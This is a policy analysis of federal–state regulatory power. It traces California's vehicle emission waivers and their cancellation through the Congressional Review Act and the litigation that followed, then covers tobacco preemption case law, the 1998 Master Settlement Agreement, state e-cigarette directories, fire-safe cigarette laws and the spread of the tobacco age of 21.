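In August 2022 the Air Resources Board approved Advanced Clean Cars II, which would end sales of new gasoline cars in California by 2035. EPA published its waiver for the rule on January 6, 2025, two weeks before President Trump returned to office. On the same day EPA approved California's limits on nitrogen oxides from truck engines. In 2023 it had approved the state's requirement to sell electric trucks. A week before the inauguration, California withdrew its pending requests for approval of two other rules, on truck fleets and locomotives.

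Opponents had already tried ordinary legislation. In September 2023 the House voted 222–190 for a bill to forbid waivers for state rules that limit sales of cars with combustion engines. The bill would normally have needed sixty votes in the Senate, which never acted on it.

The Congressional Review Act offered an easier route because it requires only a simple majority. Agencies must send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and Congress then generally has sixty days of session to pass a resolution canceling the rule. Thirty senators can force the resolution out of committee, and debate may last no more than ten hours. If the president signs the resolution, the agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. The act also provides that determinations and actions under it are not "subject to judicial review".

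EPA had never sent California's waivers to Congress, because it did not regard them as rules. In administrative law, a rule sets general policy for the future, while an order decides a particular case. When EPA granted the 2009 waiver, it explained that it was applying an existing law to one state's request, which made its decision an order. The carmakers' main trade group had urged EPA that year not to treat the proceeding like a rulemaking. The main oil industry groups had also relied on EPA's view. By 2021, however, the refiners' association was arguing that a waiver was a rule.

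In February 2025 EPA sent Congress the three waivers as rules subject to the Congressional Review Act. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the act covers, had concluded in 2023 that a waiver is an order, not a rule, and it repeated that view in March 2025. The office added that even if a waiver were a rule, the act would exclude it as one of "particular applicability" because it concerns one named state. The Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's procedures, agreed in April that the act did not apply. Even Senator Mike Lee, who introduced a bill in 2024 to repeal California's waiver authority, wrote at the time that the act could not be used against individual waivers.

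The accountability office's view fits the text better, since EPA would have to show both that a waiver is a rule and that it applies generally. EPA's best argument is that the waivers have national effects, because other states can copy the standards once EPA approves them and carmakers everywhere must plan for them. But EPA wrote in 2009 that a waiver decides only California's rights and that the wider effects come from other laws.

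The 2025 vote depended on who had the authority to decide whether the fast procedure applied. Lawyers on the industry side argued that Congress could cancel anything an agency submitted, whether or not it met the definition of a rule. The House passed the three resolutions on April 30 and May 1. Several Republican senators were reluctant to overrule the parliamentarian directly, so on May 21 the Senate first adopted a procedural point from Majority Leader John Thune that in effect allowed the fast procedure for any action an agency had submitted as a rule. The Senate then passed the resolutions by narrow majorities, and the president signed them on June 12.

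Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief from California's rules (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules*). In 2025 John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican senator, described the rules as an attempt to impose a "nationwide EV mandate" (quoted in Guillén, 2026, *EPA incites another Hill fight over California waivers*). California could not impose a nationwide mandate by itself, but many other states were allowed to copy its rules.

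These cancellations will be harder to undo than the 2019 withdrawal. The Biden administration reversed that withdrawal on its own, but a future president cannot reissue the canceled waivers unless Congress authorizes them, which would normally take sixty votes in the Senate. It is unclear how different a new waiver would have to be to be allowed without that authorization.

California and ten other states sued on the day the president signed the resolutions. They argue that EPA had no power to relabel the waivers and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers and the rights of states. A federal court in northern California heard the government's motion to dismiss in February 2026, and the suit was still pending in early November.

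### The end of the federal limits

On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded the 2009 endangerment finding. EPA concluded that without the finding it had no authority to limit greenhouse gases from new vehicles, so it also repealed all federal greenhouse-gas limits for cars and trucks. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) puts the savings at more than $1.3 trillion. Carmakers no longer have to measure or report these emissions, even for models they have already sold. EPA left its rules on traditional pollutants in place.

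Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the repeal in March. The case was still pending on November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*). A separate group of young plaintiffs asked the court to suspend the repeal in the meantime, which would have restored the federal limits immediately. In June, the carmakers' largest trade group told the court that this would have "disastrous consequences" (Guillén, 2026, *Automakers urge court not to reinstate Biden climate standards*). It warned that carmakers might have to restrict sales of gasoline cars to comply, and complained about years of uncertain policy.

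### The fight over older waivers

With the federal limits gone, only state rules still restricted greenhouse gases from cars. On June 12, 2026, EPA sent Congress four more waivers, which supported many of those rules. Guillén (2026) noted in *EPA sends more California waivers to the GOP buzzsaw* that if Congress canceled them, carmakers would face no tailpipe limits on greenhouse gases from any government in the country.

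Three of the four were the 2009 greenhouse-gas waiver, the 2013 Advanced Clean Cars waiver and the 2022 restoration of the 2013 waiver. The fourth allowed California to require that manufacturers of equipment with small engines, such as lawn mowers and leaf blowers, switch to electric models for sale in the state. EPA (2026) argued that earlier administrations had broken the law by not submitting these waivers to Congress. Under this theory, Congress can cancel a waiver of any age, because the period for canceling it begins only when EPA submits it. The oldest of the four had been in force for almost seventeen years.

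California sued ten days later, fearing action by EPA as well as by Congress. A federal agency must normally give a state that holds a license notice and a chance to correct any fault before revoking the license. California argued that turning the waivers from orders into rules would remove this protection.

On September 2 Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for California. EPA had argued both that it had determined the waivers to be rules and that it had merely sent Congress a report without changing anything. Howell found these explanations irreconcilable. A court could review a decision to reclassify the waivers, and if EPA had made no such decision, it might have misled Congress. She treated the submission as a reclassification and ordered EPA to do everything in its power to restore the position as it stood before June. The order is a preliminary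 injunction, which applies while the case continues.

On September 11 Howell also ruled against EPA's July submission of two waivers, for ocean-going ships and harbor craft. The administration appealed the first ruling four days later (Shepardson 2026, *Trump administration appeals ruling blocking EPA from sending California auto emissions rules*). On November 4 Thune, Barrasso and other senior Republican senators asked the appeals court to overturn it. They accused Howell of interfering with Congress's control of its own procedures, despite the Congressional Review Act's ban on judicial review.

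The ban's broad wording helps the senators. Howell answers that an agency cannot put its own conduct beyond the courts simply by giving it a label that Congress has shielded from review. That answer seems persuasive for EPA's decision to submit the waivers, since the act covers only rules and EPA said in its own waiver decisions that they were not rules. It helps California less with the three waivers canceled in 2025, because Congress has already passed those resolutions and the president has signed them. To recover those waivers, California must persuade a court to examine the steps that led to an enacted law.

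The September ruling gave California more time. Senators had expected to vote on some of the four waivers that month but did not. By early November, officials believed the Senate had effectively run out of time to use the fast procedure, according to *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (Shepardson, 2026). The injunction may not have been the only cause of the delay. In June, *California waivers face bumpy future in Congress* (Davidson, 2026) had already reported signs of resistance in the Senate and named Lisa Murkowski of Alaska as a Republican who might need convincing.

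### What outlasted hostile administrations

National greenhouse-gas limits for cars lasted nearly sixteen years and were strong for much of that time. The first standards came in May 2010. The first Trump administration weakened the limits, and the second repealed them in February 2026.

The greenhouse-gas limits were vulnerable because they depended on a finding that EPA could withdraw. Congress had written limits on smog-forming pollutants from cars into the Clean Air Act, but it never did so for greenhouse gases. The long-standing federal smog limits remained in force after the 2026 repeal.

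California's newer smog rules have been less secure. One of the waivers that Congress canceled in 2025 covered nitrogen oxides from truck engines, a traditional smog pollutant. The rule on small engines, which EPA tried to send to Congress in 2026, also targets smog. California says these engines emit more smog-forming pollution in the state than all its passenger cars. Inside Climate News reported that EPA moved in May 2026 to loosen air pollution rules for carmakers. A smog rule is therefore safest once it has become federal law.

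A carmaker that has invested in meeting a standard may be willing to keep to it, but that investment gives it no reason to accept a much stricter one. In 2019, five carmakers kept to California's standards after the state lost its waiver, partly because they had already designed vehicles to meet them. General Motors and Toyota lobbied against California's rules in 2025, when the state was demanding an end to gasoline cars within ten years, a change they had not yet prepared for.

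Other states that adopted California's standards became its political and legal allies, but their adoptions were not an independent safeguard, because when EPA or Congress removes a waiver for a California standard, the other states' copies become unenforceable too.

California has lost some of its waivers but kept the power to seek them. Bills to repeal or narrow that power have failed in several Congresses, so the state can still propose new standards and ask a friendlier administration to approve them. The power comes from the 1967 bargain, which opponents can formally end only by changing the statute.

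Greenhouse-gas rules also drew opposition from the oil industry, which the National Program could not satisfy. Carmakers accepted that program because it gave them one set of rules and time to adapt. The oil industry had no comparable reason to settle, since cars that use less gasoline reduce its sales. In the 2026 case, oil producers and refiners, but not carmakers, joined EPA in defending the attempt to cancel the waivers. They told the court that their members would lose money if the waivers stayed in force.

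## Tobacco: warning labels, state lawsuits and the 2009 federal law

In 1965 cigarette makers obtained a national rule that no state could add to. Carmakers asked Congress for the same kind of rule two years later. Congress gave no state a waiver from the cigarette rule like the one California got for cars. States later regained much of their influence, first by suing the cigarette companies and then through the 2009 federal law, which left the regulation of retail sales to them.

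### A mild warning and a federal ceiling

In 1964 a committee advising the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, concluded that smoking was hazardous enough to justify "appropriate remedial action". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then issued a rule requiring every pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". New York and several other states also moved to regulate labels and advertising. These federal and state efforts prompted Congress to act, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992). Congress asked the FTC to hold off, and in July 1965 it passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act.

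The act required a milder warning on each pack: "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health." It barred states and federal agencies from requiring any other health statement on packs, or any health statement in advertisements. One declared purpose was to protect the economy from "diverse, nonuniform, and confusing" rules.

The limits on advertising rules were due to expire in July 1969. As that date approached, the FTC revived its proposal, the Federal Communications Commission proposed to end cigarette commercials on radio and television, and the California Senate voted to ban cigarette advertising in print and on the air. Congress responded with the Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1969, which tightened the federal rules but took more power from the states. The act banned broadcast advertising and required labels to warn that smoking "is dangerous". The FTC could again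 act on print advertisements from mid-1971, and it extended the warning to them in 1972. But no state could impose a "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of properly labeled cigarettes.

### What the courts left to the states

Rose Cipollone started smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Her family sued under New Jersey law, claiming that cigarette makers had failed to warn her, broken promises made in their advertising and conspired to hide the dangers. In *Cipollone* the Supreme Court held that the 1965 act blocked only warnings required by legislatures and agencies, not suits for damages. It held that the 1969 wording could also block suits for damages, because the threat of damages can govern a company's conduct as effectively as a regulation.

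The justices disagreed about how much further. The four whose view prevailed looked at the duty behind each claim. They rejected claims that advertisements after 1969 should have carried stronger warnings, because that duty was based on smoking and health. They allowed most fraud claims, which relied on a general duty not to deceive. They also allowed claims that a company had broken its own promises, because it had taken on those obligations voluntarily.

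In 1999, Massachusetts banned outdoor tobacco advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and required indoor advertisements in shops within that distance to be at least five feet above the floor. The state argued that, to protect children, it was regulating where advertisements appeared, not what they said about health. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001), reasoning that concern about children seeing cigarette advertisements was a concern about smoking and health. It held that the federal labeling act preempted the cigarette rules, and it struck down the advertising limits for cigars and smokeless tobacco under the First Amendment. The Court reasoned that the five-foot rule would not keep children from seeing indoor advertisements, since some children are taller than five feet and the rest can look up.

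Massachusetts could still require shops to keep tobacco behind the counter. States could also forbid sales to minors and apply the same zoning rules to cigarette billboards as to other billboards.

The third case concerned Maine smokers who said Philip Morris had deceived them by calling cigarettes "light". The cigarettes produced less tar and nicotine on a testing machine, but the smokers alleged that people make up the difference by taking bigger puffs or covering the ventilation holes in the filter. They sued under a Maine statute that prohibited deceptive business practices in general and did not mention smoking or health. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the suit could proceed. SCOTUSblog noted that some forty similar suits in other states could presumably go ahead.

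### The state lawsuits and the failed deal of 1997

Smokers who sued cigarette companies almost always lost, largely because juries blamed them for choosing to smoke. The jury in Cipollone's case held her 80% responsible for her illness and awarded her estate nothing, although it gave her husband $400,000. Mississippi's attorney general, Michael Moore, avoided this problem in May 1994 by suing on behalf of the state, which could not be blamed for choosing to smoke. He sought to recover what Mississippi had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for people on low incomes.

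Other states followed, many represented by private law firms that would be paid only if the state won. Leaked company documents about nicotine addiction made a trial riskier for the industry. By mid-1997 about forty states had sued.

In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return they wanted protection from class actions and from punitive damages for past conduct. Only Congress could grant this, because an agreement with the states could not take away other people's right to sue.

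Senator John McCain's bill to carry out the deal raised the price to about $516 billion and offered the companies much less legal protection. Many health advocates had objected to granting any immunity. The companies withdrew their support in April 1998 and paid for a large advertising campaign that attacked the bill as a tax increase. On June 17, the bill's supporters won 57 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate in the Senate.

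### A national settlement without a statute

Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately in 1997 and 1998, for about $40 billion over 25 years. In November 1998 the other 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette makers. The states gave up their own claims for past and future health costs, but smokers remained free to sue.

The agreement set payments at $4.5 billion for 2000, rising to $9 billion a year from 2018, before adjustments for inflation and cigarette sales. Early estimates put the total at $206 billion through 2025, and the payments have no end date. The companies also accepted permanent limits on marketing:

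- no cartoon characters in advertising;
- no billboards or advertisements on public transport;
- no clothing or other merchandise with cigarette brand names;
- no paid appearances of their brands in films or television programs;
- free samples only in places closed to minors, and tight limits on sponsorship.

The companies dissolved their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, and paid for a foundation, now called Truth Initiative, to discourage young people from smoking.

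States could not have imposed many of these marketing limits themselves, because the 1969 act barred them from regulating cigarette advertising on health grounds. Companies could still agree to the limits voluntarily, for much the same reason that the *Cipollone* justices had allowed claims over broken promises. Massachusetts tried to go beyond the settlement with the rules at issue in *Reilly*, which its attorney general had announced as a way to "close holes" in it. The Supreme Court struck down the rules' restrictions on cigarette advertising, but the settlement's ban on billboards stayed in force.

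Courts in each state entered the terms as orders that the state's attorney general could enforce. Each company's payment depended on its share of cigarettes shipped nationwide, so the payments worked much like a national tax on every pack.

Companies that had not signed the agreement could undercut those that had. The agreement let them join on favorable terms. A state also risked losing part of the payments it received unless it enforced a law requiring companies that stayed out to deposit money for each cigarette sold there, as security against future claims. All 46 states passed such laws. Many also published directories of the brands that retailers could lawfully sell, a method they later applied to e-cigarettes.

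Critics argued that the agreement was an interstate compact made without the consent of Congress, but federal appeals courts rejected the challenge. The agreement reaches the whole country, although Congress never adopted it and states copied only the supporting laws from one another. It has survived five changes of party in the White House, and a new federal administration cannot revoke it because it does not depend on a federal agency or a waiver.

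The companies raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed the agreement, when a pack sold for a little over $2. The share of high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003. Adult smoking declined more slowly, from about 24% in 1998 to under 12% in 2022. Higher prices discourage smoking, especially among the young, so the settlement very likely contributed. It is hard to tell how much, because states also raised cigarette taxes, banned smoking indoors and paid for anti-smoking campaigns during those years.

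The marketing limits had a smaller effect on the industry's total spending. According to the FTC, cigarette companies spent $6.7 billion on advertising and promotion in 1998 and $15.1 billion in 2003. Most of the 2003 money went into discounts, which the agreement had left largely unrestricted and which offset part of the price increase.

### What the states did with the money

The agreement did not require states to spend the payments on health. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that from 2000 to 2005 states allocated about 30% to health care and 23% to budget shortfalls, but only 3.5% to tobacco control. Some states and counties also sold bonds backed by future payments, which gave investors a stake in cigarette sales.

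The settlement payments could lead states to side with the companies in court. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion in a fraud suit brought by smokers over "light" cigarettes, the same kind of claim that Maine smokers later took to the Supreme Court. The judge also required the company to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. Philip Morris warned that the bond might prevent it from making its next settlement payment. More than thirty attorneys general, whose states had a budgetary reason to protect that payment, asked the court to reduce the bond. The judge lowered it, and the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the verdict in 2005.

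Defenders of the settlement can fairly argue that the higher prices reduced smoking regardless of how states spent the money. But smokers, who are disproportionately poor, paid most of the settlement's cost through those prices, and many states did little to help them quit.

### The 2009 act

The settlement did not give the FDA authority over tobacco. The agency had claimed that authority in 1996, but in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Congress had not granted it. Congress granted it in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which passed the Senate 79–17 and the House 307–97.

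Philip Morris, which sold about half the cigarettes in the country, supported the bill, saying it wanted predictable rules and a way to bring less harmful products to market. R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it, and critics nicknamed it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after Philip Morris's leading brand. The companies' positions made commercial sense, because limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from the market leader, and a large company can more easily afford to put new products through federal review.

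The act banned fruit, candy and other flavors in cigarettes but exempted menthol, by far the best-selling flavor. It let the FDA regulate ingredients and nicotine levels, but not ban all cigarettes or require zero nicotine. It also partly reversed the 1969 restrictions on states. Subject to the First Amendment, states may now limit the time, place and manner of cigarette advertising, but not its content.

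The act divides other powers through three clauses, which the Ninth Circuit's *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. County of Los Angeles* (2022) applied to a local ban on flavored tobacco:

1. The preservation clause lets states and localities adopt rules "in addition to or more stringent than" the federal ones.
2. The preemption clause removes that freedom for certain subjects, including product standards, labeling and the FDA's review of new products before sale.
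3. The savings clause exempts from preemption any requirements relating to sale, distribution, possession, advertising or use, among other things. It also exempts fire safety standards.

The act is therefore a federal ceiling for the design of a cigarette and a floor for its sale.

### Is a flavor ban a rule about products or about sales?

Los Angeles County prohibited shops from selling any flavored tobacco product, including menthol cigarettes. Tobacco companies argued that this was a product standard, because a ban on selling flavored cigarettes has much the same effect as an order to make unflavored ones. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that Congress had reserved manufacturing standards for the federal government but had let states and localities restrict or ban sales. The court added that even if the preemption clause covered the county's ban, the savings clause would still allow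 it.

Judge Ryan Nelson dissented. He thought a product standard could apply to sales as well as manufacturing. He also thought the savings clause protected only age limits, because it ends with the words "by individuals of any age".

The dissent is right that the preemption clause has little effect if states can avoid it by phrasing any product standard as a sales ban. A state could, for example, ban the sale of cigarettes above a certain nicotine level. But the majority's reading fits the savings clause better, since a clause about age limits would not need to mention advertising or companies' reports to the state.

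In *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Company v. City of Edina* (2023), the Eighth Circuit upheld a similar ban in a Minnesota suburb. The court found the city's reading of the act plausible and adopted it because of the presumption against preemption. It reasoned that if Congress wanted to override such bans, it should do so more clearly.

Truth Initiative's *Federal court decisions confirm* (2026) lists seven appeals court rulings in favor of states and localities from 2013 to July 2026. The Ninth Circuit issued another in August.

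| Date | Appeals court | Rule that survived the challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Second Circuit | New York City's limits on flavored tobacco sales |
| 2013 | First Circuit | Providence's limits on flavored tobacco sales |
| 2022 | Ninth Circuit | Los Angeles County's flavor ban |
| 2023 | Eighth Circuit | Edina's flavor ban |
| April 2026 | Seventh Circuit | Wisconsin's e-cigarette directory |
| July 2026 | Fourth Circuit | North Carolina's e-cigarette directory |
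| July 2026 | Eighth Circuit | Iowa's e-cigarette directory |
| August 2026 | Ninth Circuit | California's list of unflavored tobacco products |

### The division of power in 2025 and 2026

Federal policy loosened during these years. In January 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a proposed national ban on menthol cigarettes. The FDA has required approval for e-cigarettes since 2016, but by August 2026 it had authorized only 45 products, according to Truth Initiative, and shops were selling many others illegally. The FDA has said it lacks the resources to pursue them all. In 2026 pediatricians and parents sued the FDA over a new enforcement policy. The policy lets e-cigarettes onto the market without the review the statute requires, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*.

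States responded by making federal approval a condition of sale. Fifteen had passed laws like North Carolina's by October 2025, and another 25 were considering them, according to American Legal Blogger's *28 State AGs Defend State ENDS Directory Laws in Amicus Brief* (2025). Under North Carolina's law, as described in the Fourth Circuit's *Vapor Technology Association v. Wooten*, a manufacturer must certify each year that its product has FDA approval or qualifies for an exception, such as one for older products with long-pending applications. The manufacturer pays $2,000 at first and $500 for each annual renewal. Shops may not sell products missing from the state's directory, and competitors can sue them if they do. One chain of vape shops told the court that products it could no longer sell had brought in 58% of its revenue.

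The savings clause appeared to protect these directories, so companies relied on implied preemption. They argued that only the federal government may enforce the federal approval requirement, and that states were interfering with the FDA's decision to tolerate some products. Trial courts disagreed on these arguments. A judge blocked Iowa's law in May 2025, and another blocked enforcement of Virginia's that December, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Federal Court Bars Enforcement of Virginia Vapor Directory Pending Fourth Circuit Ruling* (2025).

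The appeals courts have so far sided with the states. In *Iowans for Alternatives to Smoking & Tobacco, Inc. v. Mosiman* (2026), the Eighth Circuit reasoned that federal law overrides state law, but a federal agency's enforcement priorities do not. It distinguished *Geier*, the airbag case, because nothing suggested that Congress wanted to give e-cigarette companies the freedom to experiment that carmakers had. Judge James Loken agreed that the companies had not shown they should get an injunction, but he wanted more evidence of how Iowa would enforce the law before deciding whether it obstructed the federal scheme. That question could come up again, because the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction and the case can continue.

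The Ninth Circuit read the savings clause broadly again in *Rocky Patel Premium Cigars, Inc. v. Bonta* (2026). California requires manufacturers to prove that a product is unflavored before anyone may sell it there. Makers of premium cigars objected that federal rules already define their cigars as free of added flavors, and that they would have to pay a separate fee for each of their many small batches. Rocky Patel expected to stop selling half its products in the state. The court held that the savings clause covers requirements for manufacturers as well as shops, as long as the requirements relate to sales and do not dictate how to make the product.

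Directories depend on federal decisions. If the FDA approves more flavored e-cigarettes, a state that lists every approved product must allow them, while a state with its own flavor ban can still keep them out. In August 2026 another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned FDA decisions that had blocked more than 1.2 million flavored products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The court held that the agency had in effect adopted a rule without the required public comment. Some state directories accept certain older products while their applications are pending, so the decision could also expand what those states allow.

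Litigation over the limits of state authority continues. That same month, the Ohio Supreme Court heard arguments on whether state officials may act against illegal e-cigarettes (Thompson, 2026, *Ohio Supreme Court to decide if flavored e-cigarette retailers can be sued*).

### Cities against their own states

From the 1980s, as local governments restricted smoking in workplaces and restaurants, tobacco companies also backed weaker statewide laws that barred stricter local ones. Victor Crawford, a former Tobacco Institute lobbyist, said in a 1995 interview that the industry could not win locally, where health advocates were strongest. It preferred to settle the question in Congress or, failing that, in state legislatures. A company can send a few experienced lobbyists to one legislature more easily than to hundreds of city councils.

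In 1994 about 70% of California voters rejected a ballot measure, backed by Philip Morris, that would have replaced local smoking rules with a weaker state standard. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the number of states barring stricter local rules in at least one of three settings (government workplaces, private workplaces or restaurants) fell from 19 at the end of 2004 to 12 at the end of 2009.

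More recent disputes concern flavored tobacco products. Columbus, Ohio, banned their sale from January 2024. That month, state legislators overrode the governor's veto of a bill barring cities from regulating tobacco sales. Cities sued, and a trial judge blocked the law later that year, relying on the state constitution's guarantee of local self-government. Cities in states without such a guarantee have much weaker grounds for a challenge. The savings clause in the 2009 act cannot help them, because it limits only how far federal law overrides state and local rules.

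## Fire-safe cigarettes and the sale age of 21

Two other tobacco rules spread from place to place until they covered the whole country. One requires cigarettes to be made so that they tend to go out when nobody is smoking them. It took effect in every state between 2004 and 2011, and Congress never adopted it. The other raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. A Massachusetts town adopted it in 2005, and Congress made it national in 2019, after 19 states had passed it.

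### A cigarette that goes out by itself

A dropped cigarette can smolder in a bed or sofa for hours before the fabric catches fire. Fire-safe cigarettes have two or three thin bands of less porous paper around the tobacco. When the burning end reaches a band, less air gets in, and the cigarette tends to go out unless someone is puffing on it.

State laws rely on a laboratory test called E2187, which ASTM International, a private standards organization, published in 2002. A technician lays a lit cigarette on ten layers of filter paper and watches whether it burns to the end. The technician tests 40 cigarettes of the same kind, and the product passes if no more than 10 of them, or 25%, burn their full length, so some "fire-safe" cigarettes can still burn to the end.

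Campaigners had sought such a rule for decades. *Association between fire-safe cigarette legislation and residential fire deaths* (Yau and Marshall, 2014) traces the first attempts to the 1920s. In 1984 Congress ordered a three-year study, which concluded that companies could make cigarettes less likely to start fires. A 1994 bill to set a federal standard stalled after that year's midterm elections, and a new version failed in 1999. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for dangerous household goods, could not act on its own because it can regulate mattresses and sofas but not cigarettes, as its staff members Mehta, Fansler and colleagues (2013) explain in *Reduced Ignition Propensity Cigarettes*.

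### From New York to fifty states

New York's governor, George Pataki, vetoed one fire-safety bill and then signed another in 2000. The state's fire prevention office had to write the standard, and tobacco companies objected that the technology was not ready. The standard took effect on June 28, 2004. That day a Philip Morris spokesman told Newsday that "a uniform national law" would be the best way to handle the issue.

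The companies did not start selling the new cigarettes everywhere. New York accounted for 4.3% of national cigarette sales in 2002, which made it too large to abandon, but manufacturers told Convenience Store News that they had no plans to offer the new product in the other 49 states. Philip Morris expected the banded paper for New York to cost it several million dollars, according to the same outlet's *Tobacco Industry Prepares to Meet Deadline for Fire-Safe Cigarettes*. The company also had reason to worry about sales, because its Merit brand had used banded paper nationwide since 2000 and had lost market share. Some smokers had complained that Merit cigarettes kept going out, though the company said the decline had other causes too. In January 2005 *"Fire Safer" Cigarettes*, a report from the Harvard School of Public Health and the American Legacy Foundation, concluded that, apart from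 Merit, the new cigarettes were probably on sale only in New York.

Other states then copied New York's standard. In March 2006 the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a nonprofit that writes fire codes, launched a coalition to campaign in state capitals. Sixteen governors signed fire-safe cigarette laws in 2007 alone, and even the tobacco-growing states of Kentucky and North Carolina passed them. The effective dates that Yau and Marshall collected show how quickly the rule spread.

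| End of year | States with the rule in force | What manufacturers were doing |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 1 | Making banded cigarettes for New York, plus Merit |
| 2006 | 2 | |
| 2007 | 5 | R.J. Reynolds has promised to convert all its brands by the end of 2009 |
| 2008 | 17 | Liggett is about to convert all its brands |
| 2009 | 32 | Reynolds reaches its deadline |
| 2010 | 47 | |
| 2011 | 50 | |

Reynolds made its promise in the fall of 2007, when 22 states had passed laws but most had not yet taken effect. Even in January 2008, the states with laws in force held only 27% of the population, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Fire-Safe Cigarette Goal Within Reach* (2008). The NFPA's president, James Shannon, called the state campaign the "tipping point" in Fire Engineering's *NFPA applauds product-wide switch to 'fire-safe' cigarettes*. Shannon had an interest in saying so, but the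 parent company's filing for 2007 supports him. In it, Reynolds American warned investors that differing state standards would make production more complex. Converting everything also became less risky once competitors had to convert too, since smokers who disliked the bands would have fewer other brands to switch to.

Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts had sponsored a federal bill in the previous Congress. In November 2007 he urged Lorillard and Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, to follow Reynolds. He was then considering whether to reintroduce the bill, according to his office's *Self-Extinguishing Technology Could Help Prevent Fires, Damage* (2007).

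The state laws differed in some respects. Altria's *2007 Annual Report* lists 21 states that had enacted "the same standards" as New York, but the law firm Troutman noted in *New Fire Safe Cigarette Certification* that the certification rules differed. Massachusetts, for instance, charges $3,000 for each style of cigarette every three years and tests samples it buys in shops. These differences add paperwork, but a manufacturer can still sell the same cigarette in every state. Federal tobacco law left states free to set fire-safety standards.

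### Did the rule prevent fires?

Supporters soon pointed to New York. Claims Journal's *N.Y. 'Fire-Safe' Cigarette Law Credited with Saving Lives* (2005) reports that cigarette fires killed 43 people there in 2000, 44 in 2001, 38 in 2002, more than 30 in 2003 (the records were incomplete) and 28 in 2004. But deaths were already falling before the rule took effect midway through 2004, and shops could still sell their old stock during the rest of that year.

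The Massachusetts law took effect in January 2008. Alpert and colleagues studied home fires in the state and found that the law was associated with a 28% lower risk of fires started by cigarettes, but they found no significant effect on deaths. The Massachusetts Department of Fire Services has since published a longer data series in its *2025 Annual Report of the State Fire Marshal* (2026).

| Massachusetts, average per year | 2001–2007 | Since 2008 |
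|---|---|---|
| Home fires started by cigarettes | 252.4 | 200.7 |
| Civilian deaths in those fires | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Cigarette fires that began on bedding or upholstered furniture | 70 | 25 |
| Deaths in those bedding and furniture fires | 5.3 | 2.6 |

The fall in bedding and furniture fires is what one would expect if the bands worked, because the standard aims to prevent those fires. But many people also stopped smoking indoors. Nationally, the share of households with a smoker that banned smoking in the home rose from 10% in 1992–1993 to almost half in 2010–2011, according to the NFPA's *Home Fires Started by Smoking*. In Massachusetts, more cigarette fires have started outdoors than indoors every year since 2008, and the fire marshal attributes the shift mainly to public health efforts against indoor smoking. Comparing one state before and after the law therefore cannot separate the effect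 of the banded paper from that of smokers moving outside.

Researchers can use national data to compare states that adopted the rule at different times. Yau and Marshall examined 29,726 deaths in home fires from 2000 to 2010 and found that the death rate was 19% lower once a state's law was in force. They adjusted for differences between states and for age, sex, race and ethnicity, but not for the general decline in fire deaths over the decade. The estimate also looks too large. Fires started by smoking materials caused about 23% of home fire deaths in 2010, so the laws would have had to prevent roughly four-fifths of deaths from such fires to produce a 19% drop by themselves.

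Bonander, Jakobsson and Nilson (2017), in *Are fire safe cigarettes actually fire safe?*, used data from 1999 to 2014 and did account for nationwide changes from year to year. They found no significant effect on fire deaths overall, deaths in home fires or the number of fires started by cigarettes. Deaths in cigarette fires appeared to fall in some models, but that result disappeared when they allowed for each state's existing trend or compared cigarette fires with other fires. A drop in deaths without a drop in fires would also be odd, since the bands work by preventing ignition.

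This study has weaknesses too. Fire departments recorded no cause for 41% of fires and 54% of fatal ones. Manufacturers were also converting their brands before the last states' laws began, which could hide an effect by making the states more alike. Bonander and colleagues compared early and late adopters to check for this and found no significant difference.

Laboratory tests raise a more basic doubt about whether banded cigarettes are less likely to set bedding smoldering. Mehta and colleagues placed 864 banded and ordinary cigarettes on mattresses and mattress pads chosen because they smoldered easily. About half the cigarettes made the material smolder, and the researchers found no overall difference between the two types, although the banded ones had clearly done better on filter paper. A difference appeared on the bedding only when the researchers included one pairing that used a laboratory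 reference cigarette as the ordinary version.

The rule may therefore prevent some fires, but the evidence does not support the large reductions that its advocates claimed. States could copy New York's law quickly because the test was ready to use, but if the filter paper in that test is a poor substitute for a mattress, the laws in all fifty states have the same flaw.

### From Needham to Congress

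Needham, a suburb of Boston, raised its minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21 in 2005. Many high school students are 18 or have friends who are, so under the old limit teenagers could easily get cigarettes from someone at school. Few have friends who are 21. Early access matters because 87% of adults who have ever smoked daily tried their first cigarette by the age of 18.

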